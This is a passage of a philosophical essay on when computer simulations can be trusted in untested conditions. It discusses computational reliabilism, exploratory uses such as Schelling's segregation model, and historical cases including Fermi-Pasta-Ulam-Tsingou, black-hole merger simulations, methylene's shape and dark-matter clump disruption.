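Most of Durán's examples are machine-learning systems that sort people or images into categories. These systems produce many answers that people can later check, so it makes sense to compare a rare error with a success rate. But a simulation of nuclear waste buried for ten thousand years produces an answer that nobody alive today can check. Humphreys's point that some errors are much worse than others still applies to such a simulation.

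Simulations can also have an advantage over these systems because their users often know where the equations come from and when they should hold. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán criticises a 2016 program that sorted identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. He regards it as unreliable because the programmers used no theory of what makes someone a criminal. Likewise, a simulation's good test score is stronger evidence of reliability if an established theory explains the score.

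### Knowing how a simulation fails, and who is using it

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) say that computational reliabilism needs expanding. They agree with a later paper by Alvarado, *Challenges for computational reliabilism*, that evidence from outside a system cannot entirely replace knowledge of how it works. People who assess a system need some idea of "the sources and the nature of possible errors", as Alvarado puts it.

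This applies to simulations at least as much as to machine learning. Suppose a program for air flow fails two tests out of a hundred. The user can infer little from that failure rate about how the program will perform on a much faster flow. But if the user knows that both failures occurred because the grid cells were thicker than the layer of slow air next to a wall, they can predict that the same failure is likely to become common at higher speeds, because this layer usually gets thinner as the flow gets faster. A finer grid near the wall may prevent it.

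Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability depends on the user as well as the program. Their main example is a robot that helps the police deal with radioactive hazards and uses machine learning for some of its functions. If the screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may be certain there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable beliefs in another.

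Artificial viscosity shows that this is true of simulations too. A user who knows about it will trust the computed pressure behind a shock but ignore the shock's computed thickness, while a newcomer may believe both. Imbert similarly says that the validity of beliefs from simulations depends partly on social practices, along with the mathematics, the computation and how the model represents its target.

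Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required success rate should rise with the harm an error could do. They draw on a well-known philosophical example in which someone decides on a Friday to deposit a cheque the next day, remembering that the bank opens on Saturdays. Many people would say that she knows it will be open if a mistake would cost her a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous. Other philosophers reply that the stakes affect how much evidence she needs before acting, not whether she knows. On either view, she should check the opening hours if the stakes are high.

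The same is true of simulations. But higher stakes only raise the standard a simulation has to meet, as the second drug's narrower safe range did. They do not show how accurate the simulation is.

Since most users can't assess a complicated program themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. Developers would have to give the certifiers a list of the system's main parts, the crucial design choices, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. Certifiers have no more observations of untested conditions than anyone else, but they can state which conditions the tests covered and which known weaknesses might matter beyond them. Such a certificate for Crater could have shown everyone who received the Columbia analysis that no test supported the formula for a piece of foam that large.

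## What exploration can teach when reliability is not established

Users can learn from a certificate which conditions nobody has tested, but that gives them no reason to believe a result under those conditions. Defenders of simulation can reply that belief in the result isn't always the aim. People run exploratory simulations to find possibilities, patterns or questions, not to predict something or test a settled hypothesis, and they may gain insight before anyone knows whether the simulation is reliable. The strength of this reply depends on what they claim to have learned, because some claims require much less from a simulation than others.

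### Twelve households on sixteen squares

Schelling's model is the usual example, and a small version can be worked by hand on a four-by-four board with six households of type X, six of type O and four empty squares. A household's neighbours are those on adjacent squares, including diagonally. It is content if at least half of them are of its own type, so no household objects to an evenly mixed neighbourhood. The procedure goes through the squares in reading order. Each discontented household moves to the first empty square where it would be content, or stays where it is if there is none.

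```
Start          End
X O . X        O O X X
O X O .        O O X X
. O X O        O O X .
X . X O        . . X .
```

The X in the top left corner has three neighbours, and only one is an X, so it moves. It goes to the first empty square, the third in the top row, where two neighbours of each type are enough to satisfy it. After seven more moves, every household is content. The average share of a household's neighbours that are of its own type has risen from 33% to 75%, and five households have no neighbour of the other type, although no household wanted more than 50% of its neighbours to be of its own type.

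Each move changes other households' neighbourhoods. The O in the third square of the second row was content at first, when three of its six neighbours were O households. After two X households moved, three of its seven neighbours were O households, so it left too.

The result depends on the households' preferences and the starting board. If households want only a quarter of their neighbours to be like themselves, the same starting board settles after two moves, with an average of 41%. If the board starts as a chequerboard of X and O with two opposite X corners and the two central O squares empty, it settles after four moves under the original rule, with an average of 58%.

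These runs show that mild preferences can produce strong separation, but not that they did so in any city. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), Schelling called the work an abstract study and named several other sources of segregation, including the practices of organisations. A landlord who let only O households into the two left columns and only X households into the two right ones could produce the final board above even if no household cared about its neighbours.

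Schelling's *Models of Segregation* (1969) used its models partly to examine how far people can infer preferences from observed segregation. The later version, Schelling (1971), concluded that they usually can't infer individual motives from the overall pattern. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation arose in America. Running the model again could not settle that historical question.

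### What must be true for each kind of insight

An exploratory simulation can give its users at least five things, and each is sound under different conditions.

| Insight | Example from the board | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample to a supposed necessity | Strong separation without anyone wanting it | The program follows its rules, and the case meets the conditions of the claim it refutes |
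| A possible mechanism | A few moves make other households discontented | The program follows its rules, and real households could behave roughly like this |
| A list of sensitive assumptions | The share that households want, and where they start | The user has varied the assumptions widely enough, including in combination |
| A new question | Do more empty squares speed up separation? | The question makes sense outside the model |
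| A place to look for data | Refused applications for housing | Rival explanations predict different data there |

A simulation needs the least realism when it is used as a counterexample. If someone claims that no group of households could become strongly separated unless its members wanted to, a single checkerboard simulation in which this happens refutes the claim. But it can't refute a claim about a particular city if it leaves out that city's rents and housing laws.

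Users need some evidence about people before they can treat a model's mechanism as a possible explanation of what people do. If surveys showed that hardly anyone considers the neighbours when moving house, the mechanism would apply only to the board. A list of the assumptions that most affect the results can include only what is in the model. The board has no rents, so varying the desired share cannot show whether rents matter more.

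Asking where to look for data is useful because it makes the user compare the model with its rivals. Schelling's mechanism and the landlord's rule can produce the same map of who lives where, so a map would not help to choose between them. Data on applications would help, because the landlord refuses an X household that applies for an empty square on the left, whereas under Schelling's rule the household can have the square but may not want it.

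A new question asks for very little. Even a programming mistake can prompt a good one, though more often it wastes somebody's time.

### Exploring without an established theory

In *The Non-theory-driven Character of Computer Simulations*, Durán (2023) starts the defence of exploration with laboratory work, drawing on the historian Friedrich Steinle, who distinguished two types of experiment in 1997. In a theory-driven experiment, researchers have a well-formed theory and definite expectations from the start. They run exploratory experiments when they have no theory, or even no concepts, that they regard as reliable. They vary the conditions, see which ones the effect depends on and look for regularities, sometimes inventing new concepts to describe them. Charles Dufay, André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday studied electricity this way.

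The philosopher Axel Gelfert extended the idea to models. Early in an inquiry, people may have no way to judge whether a model is true, but it can still give them a starting point for research.

Durán argues that many simulations aren't theory-driven either. Programmers often write the rules straight into the code without first setting out a mathematical model, and afterwards nobody can trace the output back to one. This is right about how people work, but the comparison with Faraday is limited because a wire carrying a current deflects a compass needle whatever the experimenter believes, while the households on a simulated board do only what the code makes them do. A simulation without a theory therefore still has assumptions, and they may be harder to find.

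Durán describes three exploratory strategies. The first is to use a simulation to start or extend an inquiry. The two simulations of an Italian epidemic that agreed on the timing of the peak also raised questions, such as which places were most vulnerable and how reliable medical reporting was. Researchers can then add modules, as one group did when it added migration and travel habits to a simple simulation of investment in roads and other transport.

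The second strategy is to vary the parameters. Gelfert is unenthusiastic, saying that such variation "may come too cheaply". Durán replies that this ease is an advantage, and gives the example of bone. Crushing a real bone destroys it, and doesn't show how much of its strength came from the material and how much from the structure. Researchers at Berkeley simulated cow bone, once from images of thin slices and once from a stylised grid. In a simulation, they can change the structure while keeping the material the same, over the whole range from no load to fracture.

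Both are partly right. A striking result picked from many settings, like the simulated vortex, needs a further test. For bone, researchers can test a predicted weakness on another sample. Where they can't test anything, scanning the parameters shows them only how the model behaves.

Durán's third strategy, prototyping, means simulating things that are speculative, don't exist or couldn't exist. One team built a system to detect anthrax attacks from visits to hospital emergency departments. They had no outbreak to try it on, so they added simulated patients to real patient records from a period without a known outbreak. Durán thinks this let them measure the system's accuracy and speed. The number of false alarms is good evidence about ordinary periods at those hospitals, because the false alarms came from real patients. The measured speed of detection deserves less trust, because it depends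 on whether people with anthrax would fall ill and seek help as the simulated patients did.

A prototype can also be physically impossible. Durán mentions a simulated satellite for which the gravitational constant $G$ is $2.0\times10^{-11}$ in the usual units, instead of the real $6.67\times10^{-11}$. The satellite flies away from its planet, and it is easy to see why. If it starts at the speed $v$ of a circular orbit under real gravity, then $v^2=GM/r$, where $M$ is the planet's mass and $r$ the distance. With a weaker constant $G'$, it escapes if

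$$v^2\ge\frac{2G'M}{r},\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad G'\le\frac{G}{2}$$

The value in the simulation is about 30% of the real one, so the satellite escapes. No real satellite will do this, but the user has learned something true about Newton's law and checked it with two lines of algebra.

### Simulations as thought experiments

Working out what would happen if gravity were weaker is close to a thought experiment. Nicole Saam, in a chapter of the volume edited by Resch and colleagues, suggests that some social science simulations are also best understood as thought experiments. Their users ask a series of "what if" questions and explain how each answer follows from the assumptions. Saam compares other simulations to experiments. Their users generate large amounts of artificial data across many settings and look for the best fit.

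Saam's example of the first kind is a 1998 study by Michael Macy and John Skvoretz of how strangers come to trust one another. Their agents can decline to play a game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Macy and Skvoretz changed the payoff for declining, then the size of the neighbourhoods and the share of interactions that took place within them. They concluded that trust spread because neighbours could settle on shared conventions about whom to trust, not because they expected to meet again.

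The example of the second kind concerns the Kayenta Anasazi, who farmed Long House Valley in Arizona until about 1300 and then left. Researchers varied eight parameters of a simulation to match the archaeological record of settlement. Even after the environment worsened, the simulated valley could still support a smaller population, and its inhabitants stayed. The researchers inferred that social causes had driven the real people out. Saam objects that the model can't show this because it contains no social causes.

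Saam thinks that the first kind gives more understanding, because its users can say why a result changed. That seems right, although the difference, which Saam calls gradual, lies more in how people use a program than in the program itself. The Anasazi simulation can also be used to ask what would have happened if only the environment had mattered. In the simulation, not everyone leaves, which is a counterexample to the idea that a poor environment was enough to make everyone leave. But that idea concerns one particular valley, so the simulation needs estimates of harvests and of how much food people needed, which Schelling's board did not. The counterexample is only as good as those estimates.

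Saam deliberately leaves aside whether a simulation is correct. Understanding here therefore means understanding the simulation's results, which a user could do very well without learning anything about people.

### Can a simulation surprise anyone?

Exploration seems pointless if people can only get out of a program what they put in. Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, argued in 2005 that models can surprise us but only experiments can also confound us. Because the builder of a model knows what went into it, they can in principle trace even an odd result back to the model and explain it. In a laboratory experiment, however, people may behave in ways that the economist's theory cannot explain.

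In *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, Parke (2014) denies that experiments have any general advantage here. Knowing a program's starting state and rules doesn't mean knowing what it will do later, so people have to run it. Often they don't know all the rules either, because a team wrote the program or because the rules have consequences that nobody intended.

Parke's best example comes from Avida, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete. To keep a population from adapting, researchers tested a copy of each new mutant in a separate environment and removed the original if the mutation had improved performance there. The population kept adapting because mutants had evolved to respond to inputs found only in the test environment, and performed worse there than in the main population.

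Parke distinguishes unexpected behaviour of this kind from hidden mechanisms, which were in the object of study all along. For example, Barbara McClintock discovered from the colour patterns of maize that some genes move from one place on a chromosome to another. Parke thinks simulations can contain hidden mechanisms too, at least at the level of whole populations. In Sugarscape, agents move to the nearest square with the most sugar and eat it, and the population develops unequal wealth and patterns of migration. Joshua Epstein, one of its creators, said the surprise was that such simple rules were enough to produce these results.

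Parke concedes that material systems probably give researchers a better chance of finding mechanisms at lower levels, such as the molecular level. In untested conditions, this concession matters more than the rest of the argument. If an unknown process becomes important in those conditions, an experiment may reveal it by accident, but a simulation that omits it will not. For example, McClintock could not have discovered that genes move by simulating a maize plant with genes in fixed positions.

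The philosopher Adrian Currie distinguishes two sources of productive surprise. One is new observations, which people usually associate with experiments. The other is combining pieces of knowledge that nobody had combined before, which simulations do well. The simulated string of Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and Tsingou surprised physicists in this second way. On Currie's view, a surprising simulation can show people that their beliefs don't fit together as they had supposed, which is a real discovery even without new observations.

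Surprise alone is no evidence that a result is right, as Parke also says, because the surprise may come from the computation. Durán gives the example of a simulated moon under tidal stress whose orbit grew steadily rounder, a trend he attributes to an artefact of the calculation. Real tides can also make an orbit rounder, so a user could easily mistake the artefact for a physical effect. Repeating the run with shorter time steps would help to tell the two apart.

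### From the model to the world

A simulation result can give knowledge about the model, about what is possible, or about what is actually the case. Parker's example of an imaginary astrophysicist, based on a real study from 2016, shows the differences. The astrophysicist wants to know why a certain feature of the orbits of icy bodies beyond Neptune tends to have a value near zero. She adds an undiscovered planet to a simulation of the solar system, and for some choices of its mass and orbit, the simulated bodies show the same tendency.

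| Kind of knowledge | Schelling's board | The distant planet |
|---|---|---|
| Of the model | This board ends with an average of 75% | The simulated planet produces the feature |
| Of what is possible | Mild preferences could separate real households that are free to move | Such a planet would produce the feature if it existed |
| Of what is actual | Mild preferences separated a particular city | The planet exists |

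The astrophysicist can move from the first row to the second with some confidence, because centuries of observations support Newton's laws for bodies like these. The result is higher-order evidence in Parker's sense, much as a pathologist's report is for a patient who can't interpret the tissue.

The step to the third row is harder. Parker thinks the result counts somewhat in favour of the planet's existence, since the planet would explain a surprising observation. But there might be other explanations, and the astrophysicist has to compare them.

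If simulation results are evidence of other evidence, they can't be worth much when there is little other evidence. Suppose a user gives a hypothesis a probability of 20% before running a simulation. If the simulation would favour the hypothesis 95% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, a favourable result raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.95}{0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.05}\approx 83\%$$

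If the figures are 55% and 45%, because the equations are mostly guesses, the probability rises only to about 23%. If they are equal, it stays at 20%, however detailed the simulation is. Parker accepts that support as weak as in the 23% case still counts as evidence on some accounts, and that scientists often lack the data to find out which case applies. The initial figures are judgements about reliability, so someone using a simulation in conditions where it hasn't been tested may not be able to tell whether the probability should be 23% or 83%.

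Parker mentions other philosophers' more modest proposal that a simulation might show something is a real possibility even when the simulation's reliability is largely unknown. A real possibility here is one we have no good reason to rule out. Showing this may be enough to justify looking into a danger. But a program can produce an outcome we do have good reason to rule out, as the satellite simulation with the wrong gravity did, so someone has to compare the result with existing knowledge first. Parker leaves open whether a model as simple as Schelling's can be evidence about the world at all.

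### When a wrong model seems to explain

A wrong model can also do harm by giving people a false idea that feels like insight. In *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems*, Pesonen defends highly idealized models but takes this risk seriously. The paper's examples are simulations of science, including one by Kevin Zollman in which each simulated scientist chooses between two theories, tests the one that looks better and hears colleagues' results. If everyone hears every result, a few misleading early ones can persuade the whole community to adopt the worse theory. If scientists hear from only a few others, some keep testing the better theory and may eventually win over the rest.

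Nobody has calibrated these models against data about real scientists. Pesonen thinks their main use is to train people's intuitions. By working with a model, researchers learn to imagine how a complicated system might behave and predict roughly what a change would do, much as an experienced chess player sees a good move without calculating every line. People who never write a program can learn some of this intuition from diagrams and discussion. Simpler models help because they are easier to remember, criticise and apply to something else.

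On this view, people should judge an idealised model as they would an analogy, by whether it helps them form hypotheses, draw correct inferences and understand one another. But correct inferences about the world depend on the analogy holding in the relevant respects. Pesonen says that empirical claims need separate arguments, and warns that a misleading model can cause "a false sense of understanding".

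The danger grows when a whole field works with one model. Zollman adapted his model from an economic one of how people learn from their neighbours, and the first results were much the same as the economists'. Later researchers found that stubbornness or bias towards one's own group could also keep both theories under consideration for long enough. Pesonen takes this as a sign that the benefit of temporary disagreement doesn't depend on one particular cause. But most of these studies modified Zollman's model, so they could share its faults. Pesonen mentions one model of a very different design that gave a similar result, which is better support than another variation on Zollman's would be. These results all concern simulated scientists, yet some people have used such models to recommend changes to how real science is organised.

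Schelling's model could mislead a city council in the same way. Suppose the council learns that mild preferences can segregate a city, concludes that they segregated this one and stops investigating landlords. The simulation and the general insight are both correct, but the council has mistaken a possible cause for the actual one. It could avoid this mistake by asking what else would produce the same pattern, then checking records of refused rental applications.

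Symons and Alvarado concede that weakly supported simulations may inspire people, though not guide risky decisions. That inspiration is more valuable than it may seem if people can easily test the ideas. Durán describes chemists who use an imaginary piston to squeeze simulated molecules together repeatedly, so that reactions happen sooner. The piston is a computational trick, but the chemists examine the resulting reactions with more exact quantum calculations, and experimenters can then try the promising ones.

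Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate materials would work, and a simulation selects 50, of which 5 work. Although nine out of ten of its suggestions are wrong, experimenters who follow them succeed, on average, ten times as often as if they chose at random. They miss five good materials, and they find out how useful the simulation is only as the first results come in, but a failed trial in a well-run laboratory harms no one.

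The same simulation would be a bad basis for choosing a single material to build a bridge with. Nuclear waste is a harder case, because nobody can test candidate burial sites for ten thousand years. An exploratory simulation can still help people decide what to measure. If the simulated leakage depends heavily on the number of cracks in the rock and hardly at all on the rock's temperature, geologists have a reason to count cracks first. They should still take some temperature readings, since the model may be wrong about which matters more.

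## Four simulations that came before the evidence

People can sometimes check a simulation of untested conditions later, when a better theory, instrument or simulation comes along. The four cases here all began without an exact solution, and with either no observations or misleading ones. Three of the results held up, and much of the fourth turned out to be a calculation error.

### A string that nearly returned to its starting shape

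In the early 1950s Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam, working at Los Alamos, wanted to watch energy spread through a simple system. They simulated a row of up to 64 equal masses joined by springs, with both ends fixed. Mary Tsingou wrote the program and ran it on the laboratory's MANIAC I computer. Fermi, Pasta and Ulam (1955), in *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I*, credit her with part of the work but not with writing the report, and physicists have only recently begun adding her name to the problem. For one kind of spring, the equation is

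$$\ddot x_i=(x_{i+1}+x_{i-1}-2x_i)+\alpha\left[(x_{i+1}-x_i)^2-(x_i-x_{i-1})^2\right]$$

where $x_i$ is the displacement of mass $i$, and $\alpha$ measures how far the springs depart from ideal ones. The motion is a mixture of modes, which are sine waves with one hump, two humps and so on. With $N$ masses, the amplitude of mode $k$ and its energy (apart from a constant factor and some small terms) are

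$$a_k=\sum_i x_i\sin\frac{\pi i k}{N},\qquad E_k=\tfrac12\dot a_k^2+2a_k^2\sin^2\frac{\pi k}{2N}$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, every mode keeps its energy forever, but if $\alpha$ is small and nonzero, the modes slowly exchange energy. Physicists expected the exchange to continue until all the modes had the same average energy, and the simulation was meant to measure how quickly this happened. The equations "do not seem to admit of analytic solutions in closed form", and nobody had a real chain to measure.

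In one run, with 32 masses and $\alpha=\tfrac14$, the string started as a single sine wave, and the simulation covered about 30,000 time steps, or roughly 165 swings. Energy flowed into mode 2 and then mode 3, as an older approximate theory predicted. But the sharing then stopped. At one point mode 2 had more energy than all the others together, and later mode 3 did. Eventually mode 1 returned to within 1% of its original energy.

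Fermi and colleagues had two checks on the calculation. The total energy stayed constant, which is a weak test because a program could put energy into the wrong mode without changing the total. They also ran some cases with ideal springs, where the exact answer is known, and these were still right to about 1% after 10,000 steps or more. But these cases leave out the term that makes the modes exchange energy. The result itself was probably better evidence, because accidental errors tend to scramble a motion, and it is hard to see how they could have returned nearly all the energy to the first mode. The energy also stayed within a few modes under each of two other rules for the springs.

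An explanation came in 1965, when Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal studied an equation that approximates long waves travelling in one direction along such a chain:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+u\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}+\delta^2\frac{\partial^3u}{\partial x^3}=0$$

Here $u$ is the height of the wave. The second term makes the wave steeper and the third spreads it out. Zabusky and Kruskal simulated a wave on a closed loop and found that it broke up into separate pulses, which they called solitons. A pulse of height $A$ above its surroundings travels faster than they do by $A/3$, so tall pulses overtake short ones. After a collision, each pulse regains its shape and speed. Because the pulses keep circling the loop at steady speeds, they eventually come close to their original arrangement, and the starting wave almost reappears.

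This was a second simulation, and of an approximate equation, so it did not prove the first was right. But it gave a reason for the strange result and helped lead mathematicians to look for an exact analytic method. Kruskal and three colleagues published one in 1967 for waves on an infinitely long line.

One claim in the 1955 report needs qualifying. Fermi and colleagues wrote that "the systems certainly do not show mixing", meaning that the motion does not spread over all the states open to it. The simulation was right about the several hundred swings it covered. However, much longer runs by later researchers indicate that such chains eventually share out their energy, although this can take an enormously long time when the forces are weak.

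### Two black holes merging

Fermi and his colleagues could choose their own equations, but anyone simulating a collision of black holes has to use Einstein's. In empty space these are

$$R_{\mu\nu}=0$$

The symbol $R_{\mu\nu}$ stands for ten measures of curvature, which depend on how distances and times vary from place to place. Roy Kerr found an exact solution for a single spinning black hole in 1963, but nobody has found one for two black holes that merge. Nobody had yet detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that such a merger sends out. For decades, programs that tried to follow two orbiting black holes broke down before the merger was complete.

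In 2005 Frans Pretorius, in *Evolution of Binary Black Hole Spacetimes*, described a program that got through it. Two equal black holes without spin completed about one orbit, merged, and settled into a single spinning one. Part of the method was a way of controlling errors. An exact solution has to satisfy four extra conditions, $C_\mu=0$, but rounding and discretisation make the $C_\mu$ slightly different from zero, and the difference can grow until the program fails. Pretorius added these terms to the equations:

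$$-\kappa\left[C_\mu n_\nu+C_\nu n_\mu-(n\cdot C)\,g_{\mu\nu}\right]$$

Here $\kappa$ is a positive number, $n$ points in the direction of time, $g$ describes distances and times, and $n\cdot C$ combines the four $C_\mu$ into one number. The terms push the errors back towards zero. They vanish whenever $C_\mu=0$, so they leave every true solution unchanged, whereas artificial viscosity changes the equations in every shock. The program also had some numerical dissipation, which is more like viscosity, to damp ripples about as small as the grid cells.

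Pretorius ran the collision at three resolutions. In the results below, each original black hole has a mass of about 1, and a spin of 1 is the maximum.

| | Low resolution | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final mass | 1.77 | 1.85 | 1.90 |
| Final spin | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

These figures had not settled. Changes should shrink as the grid gets finer, but the spin changed by 0.01 at the first refinement and by 0.03 at the second. The comparison is also imperfect because Pretorius refined only parts of the grid. Doubling the resolution everywhere would have taken 16 times as much computing, and the finer runs already took up to several months. The energy carried off by the waves ranged from 2.3% to 4.7% of the original mass, depending on how far from the black holes it was measured. Pretorius disclosed these problems and called the estimate rough.

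A few months later Campanelli, Lousto and colleagues, in *Accurate Evolutions of Orbiting Black-Hole Binaries Without Excision*, reported a merger computed with a different form of Einstein's equations. Pretorius had cut the interior of each black hole out of the grid, but they kept it and let its central point move across the grid. They made the grid spacing 1.5 times smaller twice, and the second change altered the computed wave about five times less than the first, as expected of a fourth-order method ($1.5^4 \approx 5$). The final spin was 0.683 ± 0.006. Researchers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center independently developed a similar technique, described in *Gravitational wave extraction from an inspiraling configuration of merging black holes*, and both groups presented their work at the same workshop that November.

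Baker, Campanelli and colleagues then compared the groups' waves in *Comparisons of binary black hole merger waveforms*. They rescaled each wave by the final mass, and shifted and rotated it so that the peaks lined up. This made the waves agree in timing at the peak, but their shapes could still have differed. The waves from the two programs with moving centres differed by less than 3% of the amplitude. A newer run by Pretorius gave a slightly higher frequency. Baker and colleagues thought this was probably because its black holes started with small spins.

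The two programs that had most in common agreed most closely, as one would expect if they shared some errors. The looser match with the third program is better evidence, because that program used different equations and another treatment of the interiors. All three relied on general relativity, though, and nobody had tested the theory where gravity is so strong and changes so fast.

The first test came on 14 September 2015, when the LIGO detectors in the United States picked up gravitational waves from two merging black holes. *Tests of general relativity with GW150914* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) found that the signal had a correlation of at least 96% with the wave that general relativity predicts.

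A signal about three times as strong relative to the noise arrived on 14 January 2025. Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025), in *GW250114*, estimated that the two original black holes had 33.6 and 32.2 times the mass of the Sun, and that the final one had 62.7 times the mass of the Sun and a spin of 0.68. Both original black holes were spinning slowly, so the merger is similar to the ones simulated in 2005, and the final spin is almost the same as the simulated values of 0.70 and 0.683. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because Abac and colleagues got their figures by fitting a model built from later merger simulations. If those simulations were wrong about the spin, the fitted value could be wrong too.

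Two other comparisons rely less on the simulations. In one, Abac and colleagues reconstructed the wave from general-purpose wavelets, without assuming that black holes had produced it. The overlap with the simulation-based wave was 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match.

The other comparison uses only the end of the signal, when the new black hole rings like a struck bell. Theorists can calculate this ringing as a small disturbance of Kerr's exact solution, without simulating a merger. The measured frequency $f$ was 247 per second and the damping rate $\gamma$ was 221 per second. A standard approximation connects them with the spin $\chi$:

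$$\frac{\pi f}{\gamma}\approx0.70+\frac{1.42}{\sqrt{1-\chi}}$$

The left-hand side is 3.51, which gives a spin of about 0.75. The uncertainty in $\gamma$ alone allows anything from 0.61 to 0.83. This measurement is crude, but it could have contradicted the simulated values from 2005, which are well inside the range.

### A molecule that experimenters thought was straight

Early observations of methylene, a carbon atom with two hydrogen atoms attached, suggested the wrong structure. Methylene reacts so quickly that it is hard to study. Around 1960 Gerhard Herzberg, a leading expert on molecular spectra, recorded its ultraviolet spectrum and concluded that in its lowest-energy state the three atoms lie on a straight line, or very nearly so. Most chemists accepted his conclusion.

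The shape also follows, in principle, from Schrödinger's equation for the molecule's eight electrons:

$$\left[-\frac12\sum_i\nabla_i^2-\sum_{i,A}\frac{Z_A}{r_{iA}}+\sum_{i<j}\frac1{r_{ij}}+\sum_{A<B}\frac{Z_AZ_B}{R_{AB}}\right]\Psi=E\,\Psi$$

The four terms in the brackets stand for the electrons' motion, their attraction to the nuclei, their repulsion of one another, and the repulsion between the nuclei. $Z_A$ is the charge of nucleus $A$, and $r$ and $R$ are distances. The third term makes every electron's behaviour depend on all the others, so nobody can solve the equation exactly. To look for the lowest energy, a chemist can fix the nuclei at some angle, compute the energy $E$ approximately, and repeat at other angles. This calculation is a simulation only in the broad sense of Humphreys's 1990 definition, because it doesn't imitate a process in time.

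Charles Bender and Henry Schaefer did this in 1970 and found the lowest energy at an angle of about 135 degrees (a straight molecule would have an angle of 180). Their method could never give an energy below the true one, so a lower result was always more accurate.

The guarantee does not cover the molecule's shape, which depends on small differences in energy. According to later work, straightening methylene takes roughly 5.5 kilocalories per mole, or about 0.02% of its total energy of about 24,500 kilocalories per mole. The calculation's error in the total energy was many times larger than this difference, so the answer was right only if the error was almost the same for the bent molecule as for the straight one.

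The chemists had some reason to expect that. The molecule has the same electrons and the same two bonds at every angle, so much of what the calculation left out should also have been the same. A simpler calculation by J. M. Foster and S. F. Boys in 1960 had also produced a bent molecule, with an angle of 129 degrees. The chemists could explain why the errors for methylene should cancel, though not how completely, whereas the pendulum simulation with half-second steps was accurate because two unrelated errors happened to cancel.

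New experiments settled the question within months. Two groups trapped methylene in frozen solids and measured how its electrons responded to a magnetic field. A straight molecule looks the same from every side of its axis, so one of the numbers that describe its response has to be zero. The experimenters found that it wasn't, and estimated an angle of about 136 degrees. In 1971 Herzberg and J. W. C. Johns reinterpreted the ultraviolet spectrum and also got 136 degrees. The modern value is about 134 degrees.

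The calculation did not overturn the accepted view alone, since the first of the new measurements appeared at nearly the same time. But anyone who had rejected the calculation in early 1970 because it disagreed with experiment would have been wrong. Herzberg's data were good, but people had misinterpreted them.

### Dark-matter clumps that vanish

Astronomers think most of the matter in the universe is dark matter, which gives off no light and which they know only through its gravity. In simulations it gathers into large clouds, and smaller clumps fall into these clouds and orbit inside them. The number of clumps that survive is important because different theories of dark matter predict different numbers. Many of the small clumps probably contain no stars, so astronomers can't simply count them.

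The simulations use Newton's gravity, much as the three-star program does, with one change:

$$\ddot{\mathbf r}_i=-G m\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_j}{\left(|\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_j|^2+\varepsilon^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

The softening length $\varepsilon$ weakens the force between particles that come close together. The program needs it because each simulated particle stands for a large amount of dark matter, about 190 million times the mass of the Sun in the widely used Bolshoi simulation. Without softening, such heavy particles would scatter each other in a way that real dark matter does not.

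In these simulations many clumps disappear completely. *Disruption of Dark Matter Substructure* (van den Bosch, Ogiya and colleagues, 2017) gives a rate of about 13% every billion years. About 65% of the clumps that fell into a larger cloud almost eight billion years ago are gone by the present day. The natural physical explanation was that the larger cloud's gravity pulls harder on a clump's near side than on its far side and tears it apart.

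Researchers had also done the usual checks for numerical error. Simulations before 1997 had produced almost no surviving clumps, and some people suspected a numerical fault. Later simulations used more particles and did produce them. The number of clumps of each mass was then the same at different resolutions for clumps of at least 50 to 100 particles, so most researchers concluded that numerical errors affected only smaller clumps. But in one simulation, about a fifth of the disruption happened to clumps with more than 50 particles.

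van den Bosch and colleagues asked whether gravity could really destroy a clump. When a clump swings quickly past the centre of the larger cloud, each part of it gets a kick proportional to its distance $r$ from the clump's own centre. The energy a particle gains from the kick therefore grows as $r^2$, and a particle a tenth of the way out gains about a hundredth as much as one at the edge. The outer particles escape and take most of the energy with them. Even if the kick delivers 100 times the energy that holds the clump together, about 20% of the mass remains as a smaller clump.

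They concluded that gravity alone rarely destroys a clump, and that most of the disruption in simulations must be artificial. They thought the most likely cause was the softening, which weakens the clump's own gravity most near the centre, the part that ought to survive. A second paper, *Dark Matter Substructure in Numerical Simulations* (2018), adds another cause. Because a simulated clump has a limited number of particles, its mass is spread slightly unevenly by chance, and the pull of the larger cloud can amplify this unevenness until the clump falls apart.

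A convergence test can miss this error if the coarse and fine simulations are wrong by the same amount. Suppose that 1,000 clumps should survive, but each simulation wrongly destroys half of them. Both give 500, so the test finds perfect agreement. Something similar could happen here. In the simulation that van den Bosch and colleagues discuss, the clumps that vanished had the same spread of masses as those that survived, so the loss leaves no dip in the graph that would make anyone suspicious.

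The philosopher Marie Gueguen argues in *On Robustness in Cosmological Simulations* (2020) that an artefact can be just as stable as a real effect when the resolution and other numerical settings change. Astrophysicists often trust a result because of this stability, but Gueguen argues that they also need to know how a particular artefact would behave when they change a particular setting. For the clumps, this means changing the softening and the number of particles separately, in a simplified case where theory predicts what should happen.

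A later paper, *The tidal evolution of dark matter substructure* (2021), estimates that artificial disruption changes the number of clumps by about 10% to 20%, whereas earlier estimates had allowed for a factor of two. The simulations were badly wrong about what happens to individual clumps, but much less wrong about how many there are of a given size, because a clump that vanishes has usually lost most of its mass already and would have counted only as a very small one.

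Astronomers have not settled any of this by observation, and the correction is based on calculations and more simulations. They hope to detect small clumps by how the clumps bend light from distant galaxies, or by the gaps they leave in streams of stars.

### Which grounds were present

| | String | Black holes | Methylene | Dark-matter clumps |
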